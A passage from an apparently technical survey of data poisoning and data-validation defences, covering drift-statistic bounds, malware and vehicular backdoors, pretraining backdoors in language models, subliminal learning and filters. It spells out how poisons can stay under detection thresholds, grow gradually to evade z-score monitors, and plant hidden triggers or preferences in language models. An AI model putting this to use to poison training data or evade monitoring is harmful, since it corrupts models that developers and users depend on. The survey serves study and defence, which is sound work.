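This limits most of the usual drift statistics. If the attacker also cannot change any value by more than δ, the limits on the mean and the Wasserstein distance are far smaller. The last column of the table applies these limits to the running example, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 1%, and δ is 8 of 255 brightness levels.

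| Statistic | What it measures | Largest change from the poison | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| d∞ | Largest change in the share of one value | ε | 0.01 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Largest change, over all cut-offs, in the share of examples at or below the cut-off | ε | 0.01 |
| Total variation | Largest change in the share of any set of values | ε | 0.01 |
| Mean of a feature | Change in the average value | εδ | 0.0003 |
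| Wasserstein distance | Average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other | εδ | 0.0003 |

The pipeline has no clean version of the poisoned batch, so it compares the batch with an earlier one. The two would differ even without the attack. For each distance in the table, the poison increases this difference by at most the amount shown.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the versions of the batch with and without the poison is also at most ε. With BigQuery's default threshold of 0.3, an attacker could replace a quarter of an otherwise unchanged batch without triggering an alert on either measure.

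In the running example, the changes are much smaller than 0.01. The attacker alters 500 existing frogs and leaves their labels alone, so d∞ for the label is 0. If the attacker instead added 500 new frogs to the 50,000 images, the share of frogs would rise from 10% to 10.9%, which is still within a threshold of 0.01.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for a pixel also stays small. A poison changes the share of images below a given brightness only if its pixel crosses that brightness, and no pixel moves more than 8 levels. Suppose the poisons' values for one pixel are spread evenly over the 256 levels and the attacker raises them all by 8. Only about 16 of the 500 poisons (8/256) cross a typical brightness level, which changes the distance by about 0.0003.

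The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alert when this distance is larger than chance is likely to produce. At the 1% level, the test gives a false alarm in 1% of comparisons between batches from the same source. For two batches of *n* examples each, the threshold at that level is about 1.63√(2/*n*), or 2.3/√*n*. This corresponds to 2.3√*n* examples, so an attacker would have to move about that many values across the same cut-off before an alert became more likely than not.

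| Examples in each batch | Values that must cross the same cut-off | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 515 | 1.03% |
| 100 million | about 23,000 | 0.023% |

With 50,000 images, the 500 poisons would be just too few to trigger the test even if all of them crossed the cut-off, and in the calculation above only about 16 do. A larger batch makes the test more sensitive to a given share of poisons, but it also raises the number an attacker can hide, from about 500 to about 23,000, and targeted attacks often need far fewer.

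The mean gives a similar result. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. Chance alone makes the means of two batches of 50,000 images differ by about 0.0016 (one standard error), which is five times the largest shift the poison can cause.

Testing many features at once requires an even stricter threshold for each test, because every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses a common correction, dividing the significance level by the number of tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, counting red, green and blue separately. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each test would need about 816 values to cross a cut-off instead of 515.

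*Failing Loudly* compares several ways of detecting a change in a dataset, and a test on the outputs of a pretrained classifier did best. The smallest share of altered images in the experiments was 10%, ten times the poison rate in the running example. Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks. Any summary of an image discards some information, so an attacker can change the images without changing the summary. Most of the tests also apply to a whole batch, so an engineer couldn't tell from an alert which 500 images to remove.

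A team can improve its chances of detecting the poisons by dividing the batch. TensorFlow's software can calculate statistics for separate slices, such as each country in a customer table. If a team did this for each class, the poisons would make up 10% of the 5,000 frogs and could shift a pixel's mean by at most 0.003. That is 0.6 of a standard error, compared with 0.2 for the whole batch. If all 500 poisons came from one supplier and the team compared them with 500 earlier images from that supplier, the largest shift would be two standard errors. That might just be noticeable, but only if the attacker had changed the same pixel's value in the same direction in every poisoned image.

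### Rare values and ordinary drift

Detection is still possible despite these limits. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a chi-square test checks whether two batches differ by more than chance would explain. It can do better because it gives more weight to changes in rare values.

Suppose a value occurs 100 times in one batch of 100 million and 200 times in the next. Its share has changed by one in a million, far too little to affect d∞ or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The chi-square test compares the two counts with the 150 expected in each batch if nothing had changed. It squares each difference and divides by the expected count, which gives 50²/150 twice. The total is 33, well above the 6.6 at which a test of this one value at the 1% level raises an alert.

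No statistic is best for every kind of change. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from a maker of drift-monitoring software, describes two samples of 7,000 points in 200 categories, with a large increase in just one category. d∞ showed this increase clearly, but small random differences in the other 199 categories obscured it when measured by the chi-square statistic or the Jensen–Shannon distance. For numerical data, NannyML warns that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is insensitive to changes in the rare values at the extremes of a distribution.

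*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes the general problem of finding a few unusual values as a choice between two hypotheses. In one, every value comes from a distribution *F*. In the other, a small share ε comes from a different distribution *G*, so the data follows (1 − ε)*F* + ε*G*. A partly poisoned batch has the same form.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) introduced a test for this problem, called higher criticism. The test tries many cut-offs. At each one, it counts the values that are more extreme, subtracts the number expected by chance and divides by the standard deviation of that number. It raises an alert if the largest score is high enough. For example, if 100 extreme values are expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, finding 200 gives a score of 10,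 which is very strong evidence of a change. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) proves that in large samples, under mild conditions, higher criticism detects a mixture whenever any test could.

Checking for rare values has two problems as a defense against clean-label poison. The first is that the poisons may not have any. A pixel that changes from 120 to 128 is still ordinary. An image with such changes may be unusual in a network's feature space, where the limit δ on pixel changes doesn't apply and a small change to the image can have a large effect. The check is only useful on a quantity for which the poisons have unusual values, and a schema or a table of pixel statistics is unlikely to contain one.

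The second is that the ordinary distribution keeps changing. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that the proofs for higher criticism assume a known *F*. A production pipeline has only earlier batches, which differ from today's because of weekends, holidays, new products and many other causes. In the example in TensorFlow's documentation, the share of cash payments differs by 4.4 percentage points between two datasets, more than four times the largest change a 1% poison could make. A very sensitive test would detect both changes, and the engineer would still have to work out which one, if either, was an attack.

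False alarms limit how sensitive a team can make its checks. If it tests 20,000 features at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about 1,000 alerts from chance alone in every batch. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at their company had to adjust an earlier tool's thresholds by hand and eventually abandoned it. They also cite research that most engineering teams ignore data validation alerts.

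GATE deals with this by grouping correlated features and raising an alert only when the statistics of a whole group are unusual. This works well for a broken sound feed, which disturbs many related columns at once, but it makes a small change to a single column even less likely to trigger an alert.

TensorFlow's drift check compares consecutive batches, such as one day's data with the next, so an attacker can also avoid setting it off by adding poisoned messages gradually. If the poisoned share of messages rises by half a percentage point a day, a 1% threshold on d∞ never triggers an alert, but after 20 days a tenth of the incoming data is poisoned.

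Comparing each day's data with the previous week's can still miss a gradual change. Shankar and colleagues convert daily statistics into z-scores by subtracting the average of the past seven days and dividing by their standard deviation. If a statistic rises by the same amount *d* every day, today's value is 4*d* above the seven-day average and the standard deviation is 2*d*. The z-score is therefore 2, however large *d* is. Shankar and colleagues treat scores below 3 as normal, so a perfectly steady increase would pass. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference from months ago would detect the increase but also raise alerts about every lasting change in the product or its users.

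### Row rules, label checks and held-out accuracy

Rules for individual records, unlike drift checks, don't depend on the poison rate. If a rule forbids brightness values above 255, the software can find one offending image among 100 million. TensorFlow's software can check examples one by one and collect those that break the schema.

An attacker can get past such rules by following them. A poisoned frog image has the right dimensions, permitted brightness values and a label from the list of ten. The contractor's spam in the first section also consists of valid emails. Stricter rules would help only if poisoned examples had to fall outside the range of ordinary data, which they don't in photographs, where any pixel can legitimately have almost any brightness.

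Biessmann and colleagues add that row rules are often weaker in practice than in theory. Engineers under pressure to fix a broken pipeline may store numbers as plain text, which always passes a data type check. Software often replaces missing values with valid defaults, so a later check finds nothing missing.

Some teams also run a label-error finder. A typical one splits the training data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this for every part and flags examples whose given labels have a low predicted probability. This is a good way to find dirty-label poison, since a model trained mostly on correct labels will still classify an aeroplane mislabelled as a frog as an aeroplane.

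A clean-label poison has no label error to find, but the software might still flag some poisons. A model trained without any poisons would probably classify a feature-collision frog as an aeroplane. However, if the software divides 500 poisons evenly into five parts, each model trains on 400 of them and may have learned to classify the other 100 as frogs. Poisons made by gradient matching don't need to resemble aeroplanes in feature space, so there is less reason to expect the software to flag them.

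A person usually reviews each flagged image and corrects the label if necessary. A reviewer who sees a frog labelled "frog" will probably decide that the software made a mistake and put the image back, because people find it hard to tell that an image has been altered. Removing flagged examples without review would eliminate more poisoned images, but it would also discard many difficult, genuine examples that help the model learn.

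The last check before release is accuracy on held-out data, in step 5 of the pipeline. A targeted attack changes the model's answer for one input, so even if that input is among 10,000 test images, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. For a model with 94.7% accuracy, the standard error due to the choice of test images is about 0.22 points, or 22 times as much. The small drop in the dog-versus-fish experiment would also have been hard to tell from ordinary variation between training runs.

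A backdoor can affect thousands of inputs, but only those that carry the trigger. If the held-out images don't contain it, the model can be almost perfectly accurate on them and still give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the additional images wouldn't contain the trigger either. Releasing the model to a small share of users first has the same weakness, because the attacker can wait for the full release before using the trigger.

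In the pipeline that Shankar and colleagues describe, engineers hold out a small part of the latest data to test the retrained model. If an attacker has poisoned the latest data, some of the poisons will probably end up in the test set. Their labels are correct, so the model scores higher when it classifies them as frogs.

Feature-collision poisons in the test set could help the poisoned model pass a comparison with the old one. The old model misclassifies the poisons as aeroplanes, while the new one has learned to classify them as frogs. If poisons make up 1% of the test set, the new model could gain up to one percentage point over the old one. A team can avoid this by using a fixed test set from a trusted source, though it would need to update the set as the data changes.

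Shankar and colleagues mention that engineers can add tests that check a particular model on specific inputs. A company might require its malware detector to recognise a list of known dangerous files. These tests can expose a targeted attack if the target is on the list. They are most useful when a team can guess what an attacker would want the model to get wrong.

### What validation does catch

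Malformed records are the easiest to detect. A missing label, an image of the wrong size or a length in milliseconds instead of seconds breaks a schema rule, even if it is the only fault in the batch. An attacker who generates poisoned records with carelessly written software may make the same mistakes.

Validation also works against mass injection, in which an attacker adds a large amount of unusual data. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, 204 very long messages raised the average message length almost sevenfold. The εδ limit on the mean doesn't protect an attacker who makes such large changes. A maximum message length could also have caught each message individually.

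Crude label flipping usually changes either the label proportions or the model's accuracy. Suppose half of a company's mail is spam and an attacker marks a tenth of that spam as legitimate. The share of spam falls from 50% to 45%, five times the change allowed by a threshold of one percentage point. An attacker who flips equal numbers in both directions leaves the shares the same, but a label-error finder can detect many of the wrong labels, and enough of them will lower accuracy on a trusted test set. A few wrong labels around one target can still pass these checks.

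Sudden changes in a source are also likely to show up, because they affect many examples at once. If a supplier provides 20% of the images and switches to a camera that makes all its images much darker, the share of dark images in the whole batch could rise by as much as 20 percentage points. Separate statistics for each supplier would make the change clearer and let the engineer identify which supplier to contact.

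## Tabular data, malware feeds and language-model training text

An attacker has less freedom to alter a table than an image. An image has thousands of pixels, and each can take almost any brightness. In a table, each column has a meaning, and the values in one column often limit the values in another. For example, in a table that describes program files, a file's number of writable sections can't exceed its total number of sections, and each row has to describe a program that still runs.

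These limits make schema rules more useful. Suppose a car reports its position and speed once a second. If two consecutive messages place the car 10 metres apart and both give its speed as 40 metres per second, at least one of the values is false, although each is possible on its own. A rule that compares the position and speed columns would reject the messages.

The perturbation budget δ is less meaningful for tabular data. A column that records whether a phone app requests camera access has only two possible values, so every change to it is the same size. Attackers usually limit the number of columns they change instead, and they can copy the new values from genuine records so that every value is within its permitted range. The share of examples with any one value still changes by at most ε.

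### Malware feeds

Security companies train malware classifiers on tens or hundreds of millions of files. Many of these files come from threat intelligence platforms, which accept uploads from anyone and take the labels from a pool of antivirus programs.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker could poison malware classifiers whose training labels come from antivirus programs. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a platform, where the antivirus programs correctly label them as benign. A classifier trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software, so the attacker can later add it to malware to evade detection. The attack has to be clean-label because the attacker does not control the antivirus labels.

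The trigger is a combination of values in several columns. The attacker chooses it using SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction for one file into a contribution from each feature. A positive contribution pushes the prediction towards "malware" and a negative one towards "benign". Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features the model relies on most.

Severi and colleagues tested two ways of turning this information into a trigger. The independent strategy gives each of the most important features a value that is rare or only weakly indicates either class, so that other training files do little to counteract the poison. The combined strategy chooses values that often occur together in benign files. Such a trigger may already be present in hundreds or thousands of harmless programs, which makes the poisoned files much harder to pick out.

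Most of the experiments used EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs by 2,351 features. The training set has 600,000 files, half of them benign. The poison rate was 1%, or 6,000 files, and the trigger changed eight features. The best independent trigger made LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, accept more than 97% of the malware it would otherwise have caught. With 1,500 poisoned files, the best attack succeeded more than half the time. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Attacking a neural network required a larger trigger, but 32 features were enough for a success rate of about 95%.

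These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in benign files, but real programs are less flexible. Most EMBER features are hashed, meaning that a one-way function has turned the original information into a fixed set of numbers, and an attacker can't easily edit a file to produce a chosen hash. Excluding the hashed features left 35, and removing those that depend on one another left 17.

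With these 17 features and the same 1% poison rate, LightGBM misclassified malware carrying the independent triggers 41% and 44% of the time, and malware carrying the combined trigger only 17% of the time. An attacker could recover some of this lost effectiveness by adding more poison. At a 4% poison rate, the combined strategy reduced accuracy on triggered malware by about 40 percentage points, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's model and saw only a fifth of its training data.

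Severi and colleagues also tested whether the altered programs still worked. They tried to add each trigger to 100 benign files and 100 malicious ones, then ran the results in an isolated environment. Some files were too large for the trigger, but all the benign files that could carry it kept their benign label, and two commercial antivirus programs also classified them as benign. The malware still behaved maliciously in 61% to 66% of cases. These tests are better evidence for a clean label than most image studies offer, since those usually assume that a person wouldn't notice the changes.

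The attack also worked on other file types. A combined trigger in 1.5% of a set of PDF files fooled the classifier 79% of the time on average, although results varied considerably at lower poison rates. For Android apps, the attacker could only add hardware components and permissions to each app's list of requests. At a poison rate of 2%, 57% of the triggered malware passed as benign.

The poison rates are the least realistic part of these experiments. One percent of EMBER is 6,000 files, but one percent of a commercial training set of 100 million files would be a million. An attacker could automate the submissions, but a million altered programs from a few accounts might attract attention. The experiments don't show how many files an attack on a dataset of that size would need.

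### Readable features as a defence

Severi and colleagues tried three defences against the 17-feature triggers. They applied each one only to the 32 features that mattered most to the model, assuming that an attacker would choose from these. The first defence grouped similar files into clusters and removed files from suspiciously tight groups. The second, spectral signatures, found the direction in which the benign files varied most and removed the 15% that were most extreme along it. The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly split the data at random values of randomly chosen features and flagged files that were alone after only a few splits.

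The table gives the results for LightGBM, with 6,000 poisoned files among about 300,000 genuine benign ones. The independent trigger used values with weak evidence for both classes.

| Defence | Independent trigger: poisons removed | Genuine benign files removed | Attack success afterwards | Combined trigger: poisons removed | Genuine benign files removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
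| None | 0 | 0 | 44% | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 29% | 1,607 | 115,282 | 16% |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 33% | 328 | 45,000 | 21% |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 1% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |

The isolation forest found every poison with the independent trigger and removed only about 4% of the genuine benign files. Against the combined trigger it was hardly better than chance, removing 3.4% of the poisons and 3.0% of the genuine files. Clustering and spectral signatures were worse than chance, removing a larger share of the genuine files than of the poisons. But the trigger that evaded the detectors was also the weakest, so an attacker restricted to changes that keep a program working had to choose between a trigger that often fools the classifier and one that is hard to find.

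Reducing the data to 32 features was essential. When the isolation forest used all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisons, probably because its random splits rarely used one of the few columns the attacker had changed. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, also found that eight existing backdoor defences worked poorly, and that compressing the feature space made some of them effective.

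A simpler check on readable columns is to count combinations of values. Once an independent trigger included three or four features, it no longer matched any genuine file, so thousands of benign files with the same new combination would stand out. But a team would have to know which columns to check, and there are about 2.2 billion ways to choose three columns from 2,351, compared with 4,960 from 32. Counting would also do little against the combined strategy, because a combination shared by thousands of genuine programs can become more common for ordinary reasons, such as the release of a popular new compiler.

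### Messages between vehicles

Feature importance can also guide an attack on network traffic. Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and acceleration in safety messages, and use a classifier to detect falsified messages. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) considers vehicles that train this classifier by federated learning. Each vehicle trains on its own messages and shares only the resulting model with its neighbours, which average the models they receive. No central pipeline has access to the data, so each vehicle has to do its own validation.

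The attacker takes 10% of the benign messages on a compromised vehicle, uses SHAP to choose informative features and replaces their values with extreme ones from malicious messages. The altered messages keep their "benign" label. After training, the attacker makes the same replacements in malicious messages. Sagduyu and colleagues say the attack has no explicit trigger, but the replacement values serve the same function as one. Attack success rose with the number of compromised vehicles, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

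The defence combines five signs that a message is suspicious, including unusually high values, many malicious messages among its nearest neighbours, and near-identical copies. It relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and removes some of the others. Attack success stayed low with this defence.

The tests are too limited to show much about real networks, because they used one dataset, one small neural network with at most 22 input features and one poison rate. The success rates appear only in a graph. Sagduyu and colleagues tested the defence only against their own attack, and at least two of the signs it checks for, extreme values and repeated patterns, result directly from how that attack works. An attacker who chose less extreme values and varied them would avoid both. Each vehicle also applies the defence to its own data, so an attacker who controlled a vehicle's software could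 presumably turn it off.

The attack may not be clean-label. In this dataset, "benign" means physically consistent, and nobody checked whether messages were still consistent after the attacker overwrote several of their values. If the new speed no longer fits the reported positions, the label is wrong, and a rule that compares the columns might catch the mismatch. The defence also treats the most suspicious messages as mislabelled.

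The study also models the attack as a game in which each side weighs success against cost. Let *r*_A be the attack's success rate without the defence and *r*_D its success rate with the defence. If an attack is certain to happen, defending is worthwhile when it costs less than *r*_A − *r*_D. Attacking a defended network is worthwhile when it costs less than *r*_D. If the attack costs between *r*_D and *r*_A, and the defence costs less than *r*_A − *r*_D, neither side has a fixed best choice and both should randomise. The model is a reasonable way to think about when a check is worth running, but its costs are hypothetical and no one has measured them for a real network.

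### What counts as a label in text

In text classification, a label is a category such as "spam" or "positive review", so a clean label is defined the same way as for images. Changes to text are harder to hide, because adding a single word such as "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a picture of a frog still shows a frog after a pixel is brightened by eight levels. Attackers therefore tend to replace words with synonyms or rewrite whole sentences in a particular style, and the style itself can serve as the trigger.

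In instruction tuning, a developer trains a language model to follow requests using pairs of instructions and responses. The response serves as the label. For the instruction "convert 15°C to Fahrenheit", "59°" is a clean label. An open question about politics may have no single correct response, and two careful people could disagree about whether a slanted answer is acceptable.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, has no separate labels. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast amount of text, so the correct answer is always the token that comes next. The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poisoning doesn't apply here, because even a false, harmful or garbled document can't have the wrong label.

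Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, suggest treating a clean label as a matter of degree. Their measure, human label disagreement, can be written as

HLD = Σ 1[given label ≠ label a person would give]

The sum runs over the poisoned training examples, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The formula printed in the review reverses these values and so counts matches, but the measure's name makes clear that it should count differences. For 100 poisoned examples, an HLD of 0 means the attack is fully clean-label, and an HLD of 100 means every label is wrong. A set of politically slanted responses might fall somewhere in between, depending on who judges them.

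The measure would let researchers compare attacks more precisely, but it requires people to label the poisoned examples, which few studies do. In most studies, researchers assume that a small enough change leaves the label correct, but this assumption is often unsafe for text.

Clean-label attacks on text also require more poisoned data than attacks that use wrong labels. Fendley and colleagues cite an efficient attack that reached a 90% success rate by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset with wrong labels, but needed to poison 1.5%, about ten times as much, with correct labels.

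Some defences are specific to text classifiers. ONION deletes words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, which catches meaningless triggers such as "cf". Attackers have evaded it by using several trigger words at once, grammatical phrases, or triggers based on sentence structure. DeBITE removes words that are strongly correlated with a label. It works well against clean-label attacks, according to Fendley and colleagues, probably because it detects the association that the poison creates and doesn't depend on labelling errors. It would be harder to apply to a model that writes free text, which has no fixed set of labels to correlate words with.

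Developers of language models more often use three other kinds of check. Content filters remove text that contains listed words or fails a quality rule. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. In model-based review, a language model flags suspicious examples. Like row rules for tables, these checks can catch a single bad document in a very large dataset if something in the document shows that it is bad.

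### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much pretraining text an attacker would have to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

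The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200. When each model was trained on its standard amount of data, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

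The result also held for a different attack during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Neither experiment is a clean-label attack. The pretraining documents have no labels and are visibly corrupted, and the later examples pair harmful requests with answers that a safety team would reject. The count still matters for data validation because it removes a defence that large datasets seemed to provide. An attack that needed a fixed percentage of the data would become less practical as datasets grew. But if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, it works as well as before while the poison rate ε falls towards zero and the changes in the batch's statistics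 shrink with it.

Checks on individual documents would have a much better chance of catching the poison. A perplexity filter would probably flag hundreds of random tokens in a row, and so would a model used to review the document. Deduplication probably wouldn't help, since the opening text and the gibberish differ from one document to the next and only the short trigger is repeated. Souly and colleagues didn't test any of these filters.

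They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into a public assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The number 250 applies to a simple behaviour taught by obvious examples. Fendley's tenfold difference in text classification suggests that subtler attacks might need more poisoned examples, but no one has shown that the same ratio holds in pretraining.

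### Harmless examples with a hidden effect

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment from Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The researchers instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on these sequences. The student sometimes developed the same obsession, although the sequences contained no mention of cats or anything else a reader would connect with the obsession.

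This is clean-label data by the usual definition, because the request is to continue a list of numbers and the response is a list of numbers. A content filter has no words to match, deduplication finds no copies, and a reviewer sees a correct answer. A typical example would even pass a schema that allowed only whole numbers of up to three digits.

The main limit is that the teacher and student apparently have to start from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. One hypothesis is that a model's association between certain numbers and cats depends on its initial weights, so a student with different initial weights doesn't pick it up. Feature collision has a similar weakness, since its poisons often fail on networks the attacker didn't have. The title of the 2026 paper suggests another possible limit,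 which is that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that needs little compute and adds a small set of new weights to a model. If so, other ways of training might avoid the problem.

Betley and colleagues trained a model on individually harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, and the model took on a Hitler persona (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, December 2025). Unlike the lists of numbers, these examples contain the relevant information, but it is spread across many of them, so a reviewer who reads one example at a time has no reason to reject it.

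In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later ran two filters on this data. One looked for words that were unusually common compared with a clean dataset, and the other was a language model that was given the details of the attack. Both found all the poisoned examples, with almost no false positives. On another dataset from the same study, about Israeli dishes, the word filter found none of the poisoned examples, while the language model found them all.

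These detection rates are probably the best a filter could do. A team that already suspects a Hitler persona can easily search for facts about Hitler, but a real defender has to think of the possibility first. Deduplication wouldn't help, because different facts about the same person aren't copies of one another. A reviewer that looked for what many examples had in common would have a better chance than one that judged each example separately.

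### Filters that know the attack

Draganov and colleagues tried to make subliminal learning work between different models and on more realistic data. They had a teacher model answer instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, after telling it to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short. They then used about 100 word patterns to remove every answer that mentioned the target, and removed every answer in which a second language model detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked ordinary and concise. One, for example, converted 15°C to 59°F.

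Students trained on this data developed a preference for the target in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. Data made by Gemma-3, a Google model, had the same effect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the teacher and student didn't need to share a base model. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target as their favourite.

The researchers then tested how well data-level defences removed the poison. The "informed" filters used much more information than a real defender would have. The word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the reviewing model received a full description of the attack and its target. Another defence had a language model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the resulting data. The control removed a random 10% of the examples.

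| Target | Poisons found by the informed reviewer | Control | Informed word filter | Informed reviewer | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The filters found less than 6% of the poisoned examples in every test. The uninformed versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, which suggests that the filters flagged most of the poisoned examples they found for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. The filters themselves worked, since the same kinds of filter found every example of an older attack that inserted the word "BadMagick".

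Rewriting the answers produced some large reductions, though Draganov and colleagues call them marginal. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of responses naming Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, and the share naming Catholicism fell from 66% to 32%. The share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so a team couldn't depend on this defence either.

*Phantom Transfer* counts 11 defences, although one is the random control. Four others looked for unusual examples with a separate model that turns text into numerical vectors, and none of them stopped the attack. The last, a classifier trained on actual poisons from the same attack, stopped the version that promoted Stalin but not the other three. Deduplication wasn't among the defences, but it would probably remove little, since the examples answer many thousands of different instructions.

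Questioning the trained model worked better than searching the data, at least for the simple version of the attack. When the researchers asked the model about its favourite things, a reviewing model flagged a problem every time, though it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. The same questions were much less effective against a backdoor version, in which the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

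The attack needs a large amount of poisoned data, which greatly limits its practical use. By default, every training example was poisoned, and the backdoor version used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisons among 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their trigger occurred only in the poisoned documents. Clean text therefore never taught the model to respond to it differently. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean example can pull the model back towards its usual behaviour.

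The type of instruction also matters. In datasets of 5,000 examples, open-ended requests such as "tell me a story" produced success rates above 50%, while more restricted requests stayed below 20%. *Phantom Transfer* also didn't test whether people could spot a pattern that the filters missed. The attack therefore seems much more dangerous when used by a supplier who generates a whole instruction dataset than by an outsider who can slip a few hundred examples into someone else's.

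## Finding poisoned examples through a model's internal features

A poisoned frog image can stay within the limit δ of the original photograph and still have features unlike those of other frogs. A team can therefore run every training image through a neural network and look for unusual features, even when the pixel values are ordinary. This check comes after the schema and drift checks because it needs a network, which some detectors must first train on the suspect data.

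How a poisoned example stands out depends on the attack. In a feature-collision attack, an example labelled "frog" has features like those of an aeroplane, so it lies away from the other frogs in feature space. Backdoor poisons usually share a trigger, and a network that has learned to rely on the trigger may give them all similar features. Gradient matching can work without either effect. De Gaspari and colleagues point out that detectors based on final-layer features suit attacks that deliberately move those features, such as feature collision and bullseye polytope, but don't always work against gradient matching. They also warn that detectors that flag examples unlike the majority fail when the attacker can poison a large share of the data.

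Defenders can also look for poisoned examples in the training gradients. Most clean frog images push the model's weights in similar directions because the model learns similar things from them. A gradient-matching poison also has to push the model towards classifying one particular aeroplane as a frog, so its gradient may lie apart from the others.

### Neighbours with a different label

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for removing poisoned images whose labels don't match their features. For each training image, the method finds the *k* images with the closest features and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. For example, it removes a poisoned image of a frog if most of those *k* images are labelled as aeroplanes, even though the frog label is correct.

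Poisons aimed at the same target also lie close to one another, so they count as "frog" neighbours for each other. They can't form a majority if *k* is more than twice the number of poisons. Five poisons therefore require a *k* of at least 11, and the 500 in the running example require more than 1,000. But with a large *k*, the method may also remove clean images from small classes. If a class has only 100 images and *k* is 1,000, at most 99 of an image's neighbours can share its label.

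Peri and colleagues tested the method on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, all of which had succeeded without a defence. With *k* = 5,000, it removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and all 16 attacks failed. A simpler method, which removes the 1% of each class farthest from the class average, removed only 395 poisons.

Han and colleagues used the same *k*, but Deep k-NN caught far fewer of the poisons, with an average of 34 out of 500 feature-collision poisons at δ = 8, 85 at δ = 16 and 115 at δ = 22. The most likely reason is that the earlier poisons contained a faint copy of the target and had no strict pixel limit, so they could move much closer to the aeroplanes. Under a tight limit, many poisons probably stay among the frogs, where their neighbours have the same label. The features in the original test also came from a network trained only on clean data,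 which a team with an untrusted dataset may not have.

### Unusual directions and clusters

The spectral signature method, one of the defences that Severi and colleagues tried on malware files, looks for poisons that differ from the rest of their class in the same way. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code, but the procedure is essentially the same for images:

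1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, calculate the average feature vector *m* and subtract it from the features of every example.
3. Find the direction *v* along which the resulting vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((*f*(*x*) − *m*) · *v*)², where *f*(*x*) is its feature vector.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

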